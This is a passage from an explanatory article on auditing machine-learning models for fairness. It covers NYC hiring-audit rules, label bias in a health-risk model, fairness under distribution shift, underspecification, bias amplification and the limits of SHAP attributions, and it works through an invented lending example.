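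The required calculations do not include a significance test. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's consumer and worker protection department, lets auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still report its size and its selection or scoring rate. A percentage is a poor guide to statistical power. In an audit of 2,500 people, a category of 50 would have to be included, although a ratio based on so few would be unreliable. In an audit of all 3.4 million pymetrics applicants, a category of 67,000 could be left out, although that is enough people to measure even a small gap precisely.

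The rules also allow auditors to pool data from several employers. In the city's worked example, which American Legal Publishing reproduces, a vendor supplies such data and the auditor finds that the tool selected 48% of 1,390 men and 47% of 1,181 women, an impact ratio of 0.979. Those totals don't show which job or employer anyone applied to. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately, but acknowledge that this may conflict with the city's guidance. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it covers them. The law requires no specific action in response to audit results, as NYC DCWP's *AEDT FAQ* confirms, so an employer can keep using a tool even if its audit shows a large gap.

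### Where the federal standard stands

The federal standard behind these ratios has lost much of its official support, but plaintiffs can still use it in court. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines does not have the force of law, so employers can still be liable under Title VII. But the National Law Review reports that the EEOC has decided to stop investigating complaints based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that could contain "inherent biases".

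The EEOC's planned repeal of its guidelines would not bind other agencies, according to the National Law Review, but some are also abandoning disparate impact. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department dropped its rule in July 2026, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* describes a similar decision by the Federal Trade Commission.

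In the Justice Department's view, anyone bringing such a claim must show that a specific hiring practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative that would produce less inequality. The pymetrics figures alone would not meet the second requirement, because the researchers could not tell whether a fairer model would have served employers as well.

### A test against the wrong label

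An auditor can compare selection rates without knowing who would have done the job well. Equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration all require a label for job performance, and a faulty label can make a biased model look fair on any of them, however many people the test includes.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented this in a commercial model that US health systems used to find patients for extra care. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The model excluded race and used insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its care programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

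The model was well calibrated for cost. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the averages were also close among those with the highest scores. But the model was badly biased when its scores were compared with patients' illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors, so a model that predicted costs accurately underestimated their need.

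To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way but on different labels, then tested them on patients held back from training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
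| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it had been trained to find, but the differences in performance were small compared with the near doubling of the share of Black patients. The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation, in which the researchers repeatedly replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, using health outcomes that no model could have known in advance. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes that rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the experiments with real labels produced a smaller change.

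The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' discretion had corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

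A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* (Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues, 2023) calls this type of problem label bias, in which the recorded outcome differs in meaning between groups or is more complete for some than for others. It gives the example of cancer screening. Suppose 10% of people in each of two communities have cancer, but doctors find 80% of the cases in one and 40% in the other. The records would then show rates of 8% and 4%. A model that matched the records perfectly would direct further screening to the community that already gets more of it, and a test against the same records would not detect the bias.

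The pymetrics models used current employment as their label, which reflects past decisions about whom to hire and keep as well as how well people do the job. Earlier decisions can also leave some outcomes unrecorded.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit which begins after an organisation has chosen what to predict may certify the wrong objective. They want auditors to record who chose it, what the alternatives were and why any proxy is a reasonable substitute for the real goal. Written reasons help an outsider challenge a label, but they don't measure how much bias it causes. An auditor needs a second outcome to measure that, one less exposed to the same distortion, such as the blood tests in the hospital study.

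## When the people scored differ from those tested

A fairness test with enough people and a sound label still describes only the people in it. Later applicants may come from other places, hold other jobs or repay less often. Which fairness measures still hold for them depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of change

The invented lender approves everyone with a steady income. In the test, groups A and B each had 500 good risks per 1,000 applicants, and in both groups the lender approved 80% of the good risks and 20% of the bad ones. Suppose group B then changes while group A stays the same.

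The mildest change is in how many people from each group apply. If twice as many people from group B apply but they otherwise resemble those in the test, every rate within the group and every comparison with group A stays the same, and only the overall figures change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives an example in which a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40%, although the model treats each group as before.

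The other changes happen inside group B. Its base rate may fall while the features of its good risks and of its bad risks stay the same, which is called label shift or prior probability shift. In covariate shift, the group's features change. For example, fewer people have a steady income, but those who have one repay as reliably as before. In concept shift, just as many people have a steady income, but it becomes a weaker sign of repayment. The table works through one case of each.

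| Group B, per 1,000 applicants | In the test (and group A throughout) | Base rate falls | Steady income becomes rarer | Steady income becomes a weaker sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 380 | 380 | 500 |
| Would repay | 500 | 300 | 428 | 500 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 71% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 13% | 40% |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 80% | 63% | 80% | 60% |

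After each change, a different measure still holds and the other two fail. Equalised odds still holds when the base rate falls, predictive parity when people lose their steady incomes, and demographic parity when steady income becomes a weaker sign.

Two of these results hold generally. According to *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022), the gap in selection rates stays the same if each group's features keep the same distribution. The gap in equalised odds stays the same if, within each group, the features keep the same distribution both among people who have the outcome and among those who do not. Predictive parity can fail under covariate shift. It held in the table because the approved applicants repaid as often as before. The share who repaid would fall if approved applicants with a long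 credit history repaid more often than the other approved applicants and now made up a smaller share of those approved.

Populations can vary in different ways across places and over time. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues examined 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. The outcome to predict was whether income exceeded $50,000. Between states, the main differences were in features such as race and hours worked. Within a state over time, the outcome shifted more than the features did. A model that moves to a new state may therefore need different checks from one that stays in use for years.

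### When base rates change

As before, a group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. The first term counts approved good risks, and the second counts approved bad risks. When group B's base rate falls from 50% to 30%, its selection rate becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. The impact ratio drops from 1 to 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold, although the model has not changed. Of the 380 people approved, 240 would repay, so the accuracy of approvals falls from 80% to 63%. Equalised odds still holds because the lender still approves 80% of good risks and 20% of bad ones.

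The formula can be rewritten as FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), so each percentage point of change in the base rate moves the selection rate by TPR − FPR, here 0.6 of a point. Group B's impact ratio falls below 0.8 once its base rate drops below a third. A model that better separates good risks from bad ones has a larger TPR − FPR, so the same change in base rate moves its selection rates more.

All this assumes that the good and bad risks in group B each have the same features as before. Asiaee and Aryan consider the assumption most plausible when people's exposure to a risk changes but its signs do not, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same. It is less plausible for loans in a recession, when some people lose their steady income but still repay.

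Asiaee and Aryan prove that demographic parity can hardly ever hold both before and after such a change. Their proof rests on a single condition:

(change in A's base rate) × (TPR − FPR in A) = (change in B's base rate) × (TPR − FPR in B)

Their theorem lists two ways to meet it. Either the model is useless in both groups (TPR equals FPR), or the base rates change in exactly the ratio the equation requires. The equation also allows a case the theorem omits, in which only one group's base rate changes and the model is useless for that group alone. In the lending example, TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups, so their base rates would have to move by the same number of percentage points. Equal proportional changes would not be enough, although a remark in the paper suggests they would. If both base rates halved, from 50% to 25% in one group and from 20% to 10% in the other, the selection rates would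 fall by 15 and 6 percentage points.

Predictive parity depends on the odds of repayment, p / (1 − p). Among approved applicants, the odds of repaying equal the group's odds multiplied by TPR / FPR. If approvals were equally accurate for both groups before the change, they remain so only if both groups' odds change by the same factor. In the example, group B's odds fall from 1 to 3/7, while group A's stay at 1.

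### Changes inside a group

A group can also change because the proportions of different people within it change. In *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) use "demographic shift" to mean a change in the proportions of one characteristic when people who share that characteristic are otherwise the same as before. This characteristic can be different from the one on which the developer tests fairness. For example, a university might check its admissions model for bias between men and women, but the racial mix of its applicants might change.

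Suppose group B includes salaried and seasonal workers, and the lender approves 80% of the good risks among the salaried but only 20% among the seasonal. If a tenth of the group's good risks are seasonal workers, the true positive rate for group B is 74%, six points below group A's. If seasonal workers' share rises to half, the rate falls to 50% and the gap widens to 30 points, even though the lender treats each salaried or seasonal worker as it did before. The lender could have foreseen this by testing the two kinds of worker separately, but only if it had thought to ask about seasonal work and had enough seasonal workers in the test.

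The same can happen with characteristics of the setting, such as hospital equipment. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that is fair under one condition and unfair under another. For example, a diagnostic model might have no gap between men and women on images from an old scanner and a 20-point gap on images from a new one. If the new scanner takes the same share of men's and women's images, the overall gap is 2 points when that share is a tenth and 18 points when it is nine-tenths.

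An and colleagues distinguish this case, in which both scanners appear in the original data, from one in which the new scanner does not. In the first case, a developer can look for gaps on each scanner in advance. In the second, the developer cannot use the old images to predict how the model will behave on the new ones.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether fairness at one hospital predicts fairness elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race combined). For each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, they used six training methods, some designed to reduce unfairness, with 12 settings per method and three random starts per setting. They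 then ran the same models on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

They measured fairness by the error most likely to delay treatment. For models that looked for a disease, this was the share of sick patients the model missed. For models that identified healthy X-rays, it was the share of sick patients the model passed as healthy.

The corrective methods worked in Boston. A standard model for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, and some of the methods closed it with little loss of overall performance. But models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness at the other sites ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs by age, to −0.50, for collapsed lungs by sex and race. It was negative in five of the 16 combinations,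 meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites, and positive but weak, below 0.5, in three more. Overall performance carried over well in every combination.

A negative correlation is calculated across many models, so it does not mean that a particular model's gap reversed. The 16 results also overlap because they come from the same patients, and only the Californian images allowed an outside test by race. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that the fairest model at one hospital will be the fairest at the next.

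A gap in error rates between men and women can appear when a model is used in a new place. Researchers trained one model in California to identify healthy X-rays. There, the rates at which it wrongly labelled sick men and sick women as healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate was 0.8 points higher than in California for men and 3.9 points higher for women, and the gap grew to 3.2 points.

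Base rates and images both differed significantly between sites for most groups, so the study does not isolate the effect of either kind of shift. The researchers also measured how easily they could predict a patient's age, race or sex from each model's internal representation of an image. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping, the models that encoded the least of this information had smaller gaps on average than those chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. A model that relies on signs of age or race as a shortcut to a diagnosis may do badly where that shortcut no longer works. But a model can encode such information without using it, and an average over 42 combinations may not hold at a particular hospital.

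Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical models on outside data.

### Eleven years of operations

Fairness can also change in the same health system over time. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1.74 million operations on US military veterans between 2013 and 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 records, without race as a feature, to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They checked the models every three months for the next ten years, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

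The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but it fell faster for Black patients, which opened a gap between the two groups. The difference in accuracy between men and women also grew in all three models. The readmission model performed worse overall, but its race gaps stayed stable.

A few gaps narrowed, though not always because the model had improved. The pneumonia model's predicted risks were originally more reliable for men than for women. They became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, so the model became fairer by this measure. Meanwhile, its gap in accuracy between men and women grew.

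Which sex fared better also depended on the measure. In 2013 the pneumonia model was 9 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but the share of future pneumonia cases it identified was 18 points lower among women. Because pneumonia was rare, accuracy depended mostly on how often the model was right about patients who did not develop it.

The researchers also ran a second version of each model, which they adjusted whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the results for patients as a whole. For readmission, the adjustments returned the accuracy gap between men and women to near its original size. For death, the adjustments limited the gap's growth, and for pneumonia they had no detectable effect on it. The adjustments made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap between them. They also improved that model's predicted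 risks more for men than for women, which restored a gap in reliability that had been shrinking.

The last result probably arose because there were about ten operations on men for every one on a woman. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for everyone, but the true risk has risen to 12% for men and stayed at 10% for women. The average risk across all patients is then about 11.8%. Raising every prediction to that figure cuts the error for men from 2 points to 0.2 and raises the error for women from zero to 1.8. An adjustment that is correct on average can therefore reduce the error for the larger group while increasing it for the smaller one.

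Davis and colleagues built these models for the study, so the results describe how predictions would have changed, not how doctors would have used them. They also tested many trends without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the trends may be due to chance, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 1% instead of 5%. The study does not establish which kind of shift caused the trends, though the population was clearly changing. The share of operations on women rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

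### Diagnosing the change

Developers are more likely to choose the right repair if they know what has changed. Schrouff and colleagues, at Google, devised a way to identify such changes and applied it to a model that they had trained to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from the United States. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 1 percentage point on other US cases and almost 13 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

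Their method starts with a diagram of what causes what. Age and sex influence which skin conditions people have, and all three influence what the photographs look like. The researchers then test whether each item differs between the two countries while holding its causes constant. To test the conditions, for instance, they reweighted the cases so that the two countries matched in age and sex, then compared how common each condition was. They found differences at every stage, so none of the requirements for fairness to carry over was met. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common even among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even for the same condition.

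A second case shows that correcting a model without allowing for the shift can widen the gaps between groups. The researchers trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, then applied it to patients in cardiac units. They adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units, which removed almost the entire gap there. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased that gap from 0.05 to 0.16. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups shrank from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units but reached 11.4 in the cardiac ones.

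The diagnosis requires outcomes from the new population, which a developer may not have before release, and it can miss a real change when there are few cases. It also relies on an assumed diagram, which may omit something important. In the intensive care data, the reason for admission probably caused most of the differences, but the researchers had no record of it.

### Guarantees for the worst case

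Some methods try to guarantee fairness before the new population arrives. Giguere and colleagues designed one, Shifty, for demographic shift. The developer specifies a range for the future proportions, for example that between 5% and 15% of group B's good risks will be seasonal workers. Shifty trains a candidate model on part of the data and uses the rest to estimate how unfair the model could be anywhere in that range, with a margin for sampling error. If the worst case exceeds the developer's limit, Shifty returns no model.

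With the invented lender's figures and a limit of 10 points on the gap in true positive rates, a share of 15% would give a gap of 9 points and could pass, given enough data. A share of 30% would give a gap of 18 points and fail. The guarantee no longer applies if the share falls outside the range, for example because half the good risks turn out to be seasonal workers, or if the lender begins to approve a smaller proportion of seasonal workers than it did in the test.

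Giguere and colleagues report that models trained with Shifty stayed fair in experiments on US census and Brazilian university records, while those trained with earlier methods sometimes did not. They created the population shifts by resampling the records so that Shifty's assumptions held. This was a sensible way to check the mathematics, but it does not show how often real populations change in this way.

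Chen and colleagues instead calculate how far the gap in selection rates could grow. When only base rates change, they multiply the largest possible change in each group's base rate by TPR − FPR and add the results. If group B's base rate could move by 20 points and group A's not at all, the limit is 20 × 0.6, or 12 points, which is the gap that opened when group B's selection rate fell from 50% to 38%. If both could move by 20 points, the limit is 24 points. On the census records, this calculation overestimated the changes over time but gave the right order of magnitude. They have a separate limit for covariate shift, but the two limits cannot simply be added when both kinds of change occur.

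A guarantee can cover less than it seems to. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) calculate the worst gap across all populations within a chosen distance of the tested one. Their definition of distance allows people's features to change but not their group or outcome, so every population they consider has the original group sizes and base rates. Their guarantee would therefore not cover the fall in group B's base rate, however large a distance an auditor chose. Taturyan and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds for any mix of groups, even if the future mix is unknown. But it requires everything within each group to stay the same, in which case the ordinary gap between the groups would not have changed anyway.

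For new conditions such as an unfamiliar scanner, An and colleagues instead continue training the model on unlabelled images from the new setting. They train it to give the same answer for an image and for altered versions of it, with extra emphasis on groups for which its answers are less consistent. The theory behind this method assumes that such alterations can link the old images to the new ones within each group, which a developer cannot confirm without labels from the new setting.

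### Resetting thresholds without new outcomes

A lender sees new applications immediately but may wait years to learn who repays. Asiaee and Aryan's method uses the applications alone. If TPR and FPR have not changed, the lender can work backwards from the selection rate to the base rate. For group B,

base rate = (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30

The method then corrects the predicted probabilities for the new base rate and gives each group its own threshold to equalise selection rates. In a simulation, this cut the gap in selection rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.0 and reduced accuracy from 82.7% to about 81%. It also raised the gap in equalised odds from about 0.03 to 0.15, because equalised odds still held after the shift and the new thresholds disrupted it.

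Equalising selection rates does not require the base rate. The lender can lower group B's threshold until it approves the right number of people, and in the simulation this simpler method did almost as well, with a gap of 2.3 points. The estimated base rate helps predict how many of the new borrowers will default. With both methods, the lender needs to know each applicant's group when setting the threshold, and Giguere and colleagues point out that some laws prohibit the use of race or sex in hiring decisions.

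A larger problem is that the estimate can be wrong without any sign of it in the applications. In the earlier table, the lender approved 380 people from group B both when the base rate fell and when steady incomes became rarer. The formula gives a base rate of 30% in both cases, but the true rate in the second is about 43%. A lender committed to equalised odds would leave its threshold unchanged if it believed the base rate had fallen. If steady incomes had actually become rarer, it would then be approving 71% of group B's good risks and 80% of group A's.

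More features would help somewhat. If the base rate is all that has changed, the new applicants must look like some mix of the old good risks and the old bad risks. If no mix could produce the pattern observed, this explanation is ruled out, but a match would not prove it.

Repayment records would distinguish between these two explanations. If the base rate has fallen, 63% of the approved applicants in group B will repay, and if steady incomes have become rarer, 80% will. A hundred completed loans would usually be enough to tell the difference.

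## How feature weights produce unequal outcomes

Two models can get identical results in a fairness test but weight features differently. If the applicants then change, that difference can make one model's decisions unequal across groups while the other's stay equal.

### Two models with the same test results

The invented lender scores applicants as 0.6 × S + 0.4 × H, where S is steady income and H is long credit history, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Suppose it swaps the weights:

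score = 0.4 × S + 0.6 × H

An applicant with only a steady income now scores 0.4 and one with only a long credit history scores 0.6, so the lender approves exactly the applicants who have a long credit history. Suppose also that credit history is as informative as income in both groups, so that 80% of applicants who would repay have a long history, as do 20% of those who would not. The new "history model" then gets the same test results as the old "income model". In both groups, each model approves 500 of every 1,000 applicants, including 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so the two models score the same on every fairness measure.

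However, the two models do not approve all the same people. If income and credit history are unrelated within each group, good risks and bad risks, the models reach different decisions on 32% of applicants.

After the test, recent immigrants begin to apply and join group B. They repay as reliably as anyone else and are just as likely to have a steady income, but few have a long credit history. Now only 50% of group B's good risks have a long credit history, while the share among its bad risks is still 20%.

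| Group B, per 1,000 applicants | Income model | History model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the test | 500 | 500 |
| Approved after the newcomers join | 500 | 350 |
| Good risks approved after the newcomers join | 400 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Impact ratio after the newcomers join | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The history model now approves 35% of group B and 50% of group A, while the income model still approves half of each. The income model isn't fairer in general, because it would have produced a gap if the newcomers had been seasonal workers with long credit histories. To choose between the models, the lender would need some idea of who is likely to apply next, and the test results don't show this.

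### Underspecification

Many different models fit the training and test data about equally well, so the data do not determine how the chosen model will behave elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

A different problem arises when a model has to rely on a misleading feature to achieve the highest accuracy on the test data. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they believe to be cancerous, and a model trained on photographs of those lesions may learn to look for the ink. Every model that is highly accurate on such photographs will tend to have the same flaw. When a problem is underspecified, by contrast, only some of the accurate models have a given flaw, so the developer could have avoided it without losing accuracy.

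D'Amour and colleagues showed this with linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so often that one can stand in for another, so developers usually sort them into clusters and use one variant from each. The researchers built 1,000 models that used different variants from the same clusters. The models performed about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their performance varied far more on people classed in the study as "non-British". The models' rankings on the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135).

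The researchers found similar variation in how strongly language models associated jobs with gender. They trained 100 versions of a model to judge how similar two sentences are, changing only the random starting points. Accuracy barely differed, but the correlation between the models' gender associations and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Evidence from ten models for diagnosing skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy for one skin type varied between models somewhat more than chance would explain, and they described that result as exploratory.

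They recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviour that an ordinary test does not. The lender could simulate a group B in which only half the good risks have a long credit history. Or it could remove the credit history from individual applications and see whether the decisions change. The income model's decisions would stay the same, whereas the history model would reject everyone it had previously approved. Either test would expose the difference before release if someone thought to check the effect of credit history.

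### When a proxy absorbs the effect of group membership

In the lending example, an arbitrary choice of weights caused the gap. Training can also produce weights that disadvantage a group for more systematic reasons, for example when a relevant variable is missing.

Suppose the label y depends on a feature x and on group membership g, which is 1 for group B and 0 for group A:

y = a + b × x + c × g + error

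If the developer omits g and fits a straight line to x alone by least squares, the weight on x will on average be

b + c × Cov(x, g) / Var(x)

The first term is the feature's own effect. The second is the effect of group membership multiplied by how strongly the feature predicts membership. If x is a yes-or-no feature, Cov(x, g) / Var(x) is group B's share of the people who have the feature minus its share of those who do not.

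Suppose the groups are equal in size, and 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in a certain district. Living there has no effect on repayment, so b is zero. But the lender's staff used to record late payments more strictly for group B, which lowered the group's recorded repayment rate by 10 percentage points. Group B makes up 80% of the people inside the district and 20% of those outside, a difference of 0.6. The weight on living in the district is therefore 0 + (−10) × 0.6, or −6 percentage points.

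The model now predicts repayment rates that are 3.6 points lower on average for group B than for group A, because the share of group B living in the district is 60 percentage points higher. Leaving out group membership removed only about two-thirds of the bias in the labels, and predicted rates are also 6 points lower for members of group A who live in the district. With more proxies, the model could identify group B more accurately and reproduce more of the original 10-point bias. More records of the same kind would not help, because the model would only estimate the wrong weight more precisely.

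One remedy is to include group membership during training and then enter the same value for everyone when scoring. In this example, the district's weight would fall to zero. The lender would have to record people's group membership and use it to build the model, which may be legally risky. If the 10-point difference were real rather than a product of biased records, the remedy would also make the predictions less accurate.

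### When two groups share one weight

A single weight can also be wrong for a group because the same feature can predict the outcome more strongly in one group than in another. Suppose each extra year in the same job raises the chance of repayment by 5 percentage points in group A but by only 1 point in group B, whose members often work on short contracts. If time in the job is distributed identically in both groups, least squares sets the weight to the average of the two effects, weighted by group size. With 90% of the records from group A, the weight is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1, or 4.6 points per year. For someone in group B who has spent two years less than average in their job, the model lowers the predicted chance of repayment by 9.2 points, although the true difference is 2 points.

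Collecting equal numbers of records from each group would change the weight to 3 points, which is wrong by 2 points for both groups. This would help group B, but only a model that allows a different weight for each group could fit both.

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) worked out when a shared model amplifies bias, meaning that it produces a larger difference in error between two groups than separate models for each group would. Their equations, which closely matched their simulations, show that this can happen even when the groups are equal in size and no misleading correlations exist. The effect was especially strong in models with more adjustable parameters than training examples when the number of features was close to the number of examples.

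But sharing a model between groups can also help. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to sort images of red and green digits after giving wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Separate models for each colour had very different error rates, while a shared model did about equally well on both because it learned from the cleaner red examples what it needed for the green ones. A small group with poor records may therefore benefit from a shared model if its features relate to the outcome as they do in the larger group. The theory covers linear models and a simplified kind of neural network, so it shows what can happen but can't be used to predict the gap in a particular system.

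### When weak features get too much weight

Training can also give too much weight to features that are only slightly informative. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) studied models trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error. The models gave too much weight to weak features when training examples were scarce. If most of those features point towards the same prediction, the small errors add up, and the model makes that prediction too often.

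In one simulation, the two outcomes were equally common. Each had one strong feature pointing towards it, but 1,000 weak features all pointed towards the same outcome. The trained models predicted that outcome 24.1 percentage points more often than it occurred. With more training data, the excess weights shrank and the bias faded, whereas errors caused by an omitted variable or a shared weight do not fade with more data.

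Leino and colleagues could often reduce the bias by keeping only the most influential features. In a dataset on glioma, a type of brain tumour, the excess fell from 17.4 points to 12.2, and accuracy rose slightly. In another dataset, the excess fell only from 23.1 points to 22.6.

"Bias" in this work means predicting one outcome too often, not treating social groups unequally. It creates a gap between groups if one group has more of the overweighted features. Suppose a lender's model uses 20 weak signs of default, each of which should add 1 point to an applicant's risk score but adds 3 after training. If people in group B have 10 of these signs on average and people in group A have 5, the average difference in risk scores should be 5 points, but the model makes it 15.

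In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues found that models exaggerated group differences in their training data mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the outcome. The strength of the effect also varied with model size and the amount of training data. Subramonian and colleagues showed that irrelevant features that vary only within a minority group can raise that group's error, and that a larger model does not always fix this.

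### Why a weight is not the same as influence

An auditor cannot find the feature responsible for a gap just by looking for the largest weight. A weight depends on units, so measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes its weight 1,000 times larger without changing any prediction. When features are correlated, the individual weights can also be close to arbitrary. If everyone with a steady income (S) also had a long credit history (H), and nobody else did, then 0.6 × S + 0.4 × H would give the same scores as 0.1 × S + 0.9 × H.

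In a linear model, the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of each feature's weight multiplied by the difference in that feature's average. A feature that is equally common in both groups adds nothing to the gap, however large its weight. After the newcomers join, 50% of group A and 35% of group B have a long credit history, while steady income remains equally common. The gap in average scores is 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.06, in the income model and 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09, in the history model. Those figures are fairly close, but the gap in approval rates is zero in the income model and 15 percentage points in the history model, because the threshold determines which differences in score change a decision.

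### What attribution methods can show

For more complicated models, auditors often use attribution methods, which divide a prediction among the features. The best known, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. For a linear model, the simplest version equals the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

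Under the income model, an applicant with a long credit history but no steady income scores 0.4, compared with an average of 0.5. Income contributes 0.6 × (0 − 0.5), or −0.3, to the difference, and credit history contributes 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), or +0.2. These contributions correctly explain the score, but they could mislead someone who wanted to understand the decision, because credit history never affects who gets a loan under that model.

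Correlated features also cause trouble because SHAP has to fill in values for the features it has not yet revealed. One version takes those values from random applicants, and another takes them from applicants who share the features already revealed. Suppose race and postcode match perfectly and the model uses only postcode. The first version gives race no credit, while the second splits the credit equally between the two features. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that the way SHAP divides credit between protected characteristics and their proxies can mislead people about where discrimination comes from.

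A model can treat groups unequally even when the Shapley value for group membership is zero. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves this with a model that uses a feature x but not the protected characteristic, which equals x². Suppose x can be −1, 0 or 1, and the model approves only people with x = 1. If −1 and 1 are equally common, the model approves half of the group with x² = 1 and nobody in the group with x² = 0, although it gives the protected characteristic no weight.

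A similar pattern appears in *FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a tool for finding bias in neural networks. In a model trained on US census data to predict income, race had a SHAP importance of 0.010, yet the impact ratio between racial groups was 0.564. The paper suggests that race influenced the predictions through proxies. This may be true, but the two numbers cannot establish it, because incomes in the data differ by race and even a perfect model would have unequal selection rates.

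The results also depend on how developers prepare the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that dividing a feature such as age into different ranges can change its importance ranking. A company could use this to make a sensitive feature look unimportant.

A more direct approach is to apply Shapley values to the gap itself. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) does this for differences in selection rates, true positive rates and other measures, attributing part of each gap to particular features. Developers can use the results to decide where to look, but not to predict what would happen if they removed a feature and retrained the model, because the remaining features might take over its role. The method also would not have helped the lender foresee the problem with the newcomers, because credit history was equally common in groups A and B in the test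 and had not yet produced a gap.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a case that concerned a feature describing applicants' colleges instead of the applicants themselves. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the state Attorney General's Office, presents the case as one about artificial intelligence. According to the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of the settlement, the refinancing model was originally a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. The formula for omitted variables therefore doesn't explain how this model got its weights, although a weight can disadvantage a group whoever or whatever sets it.

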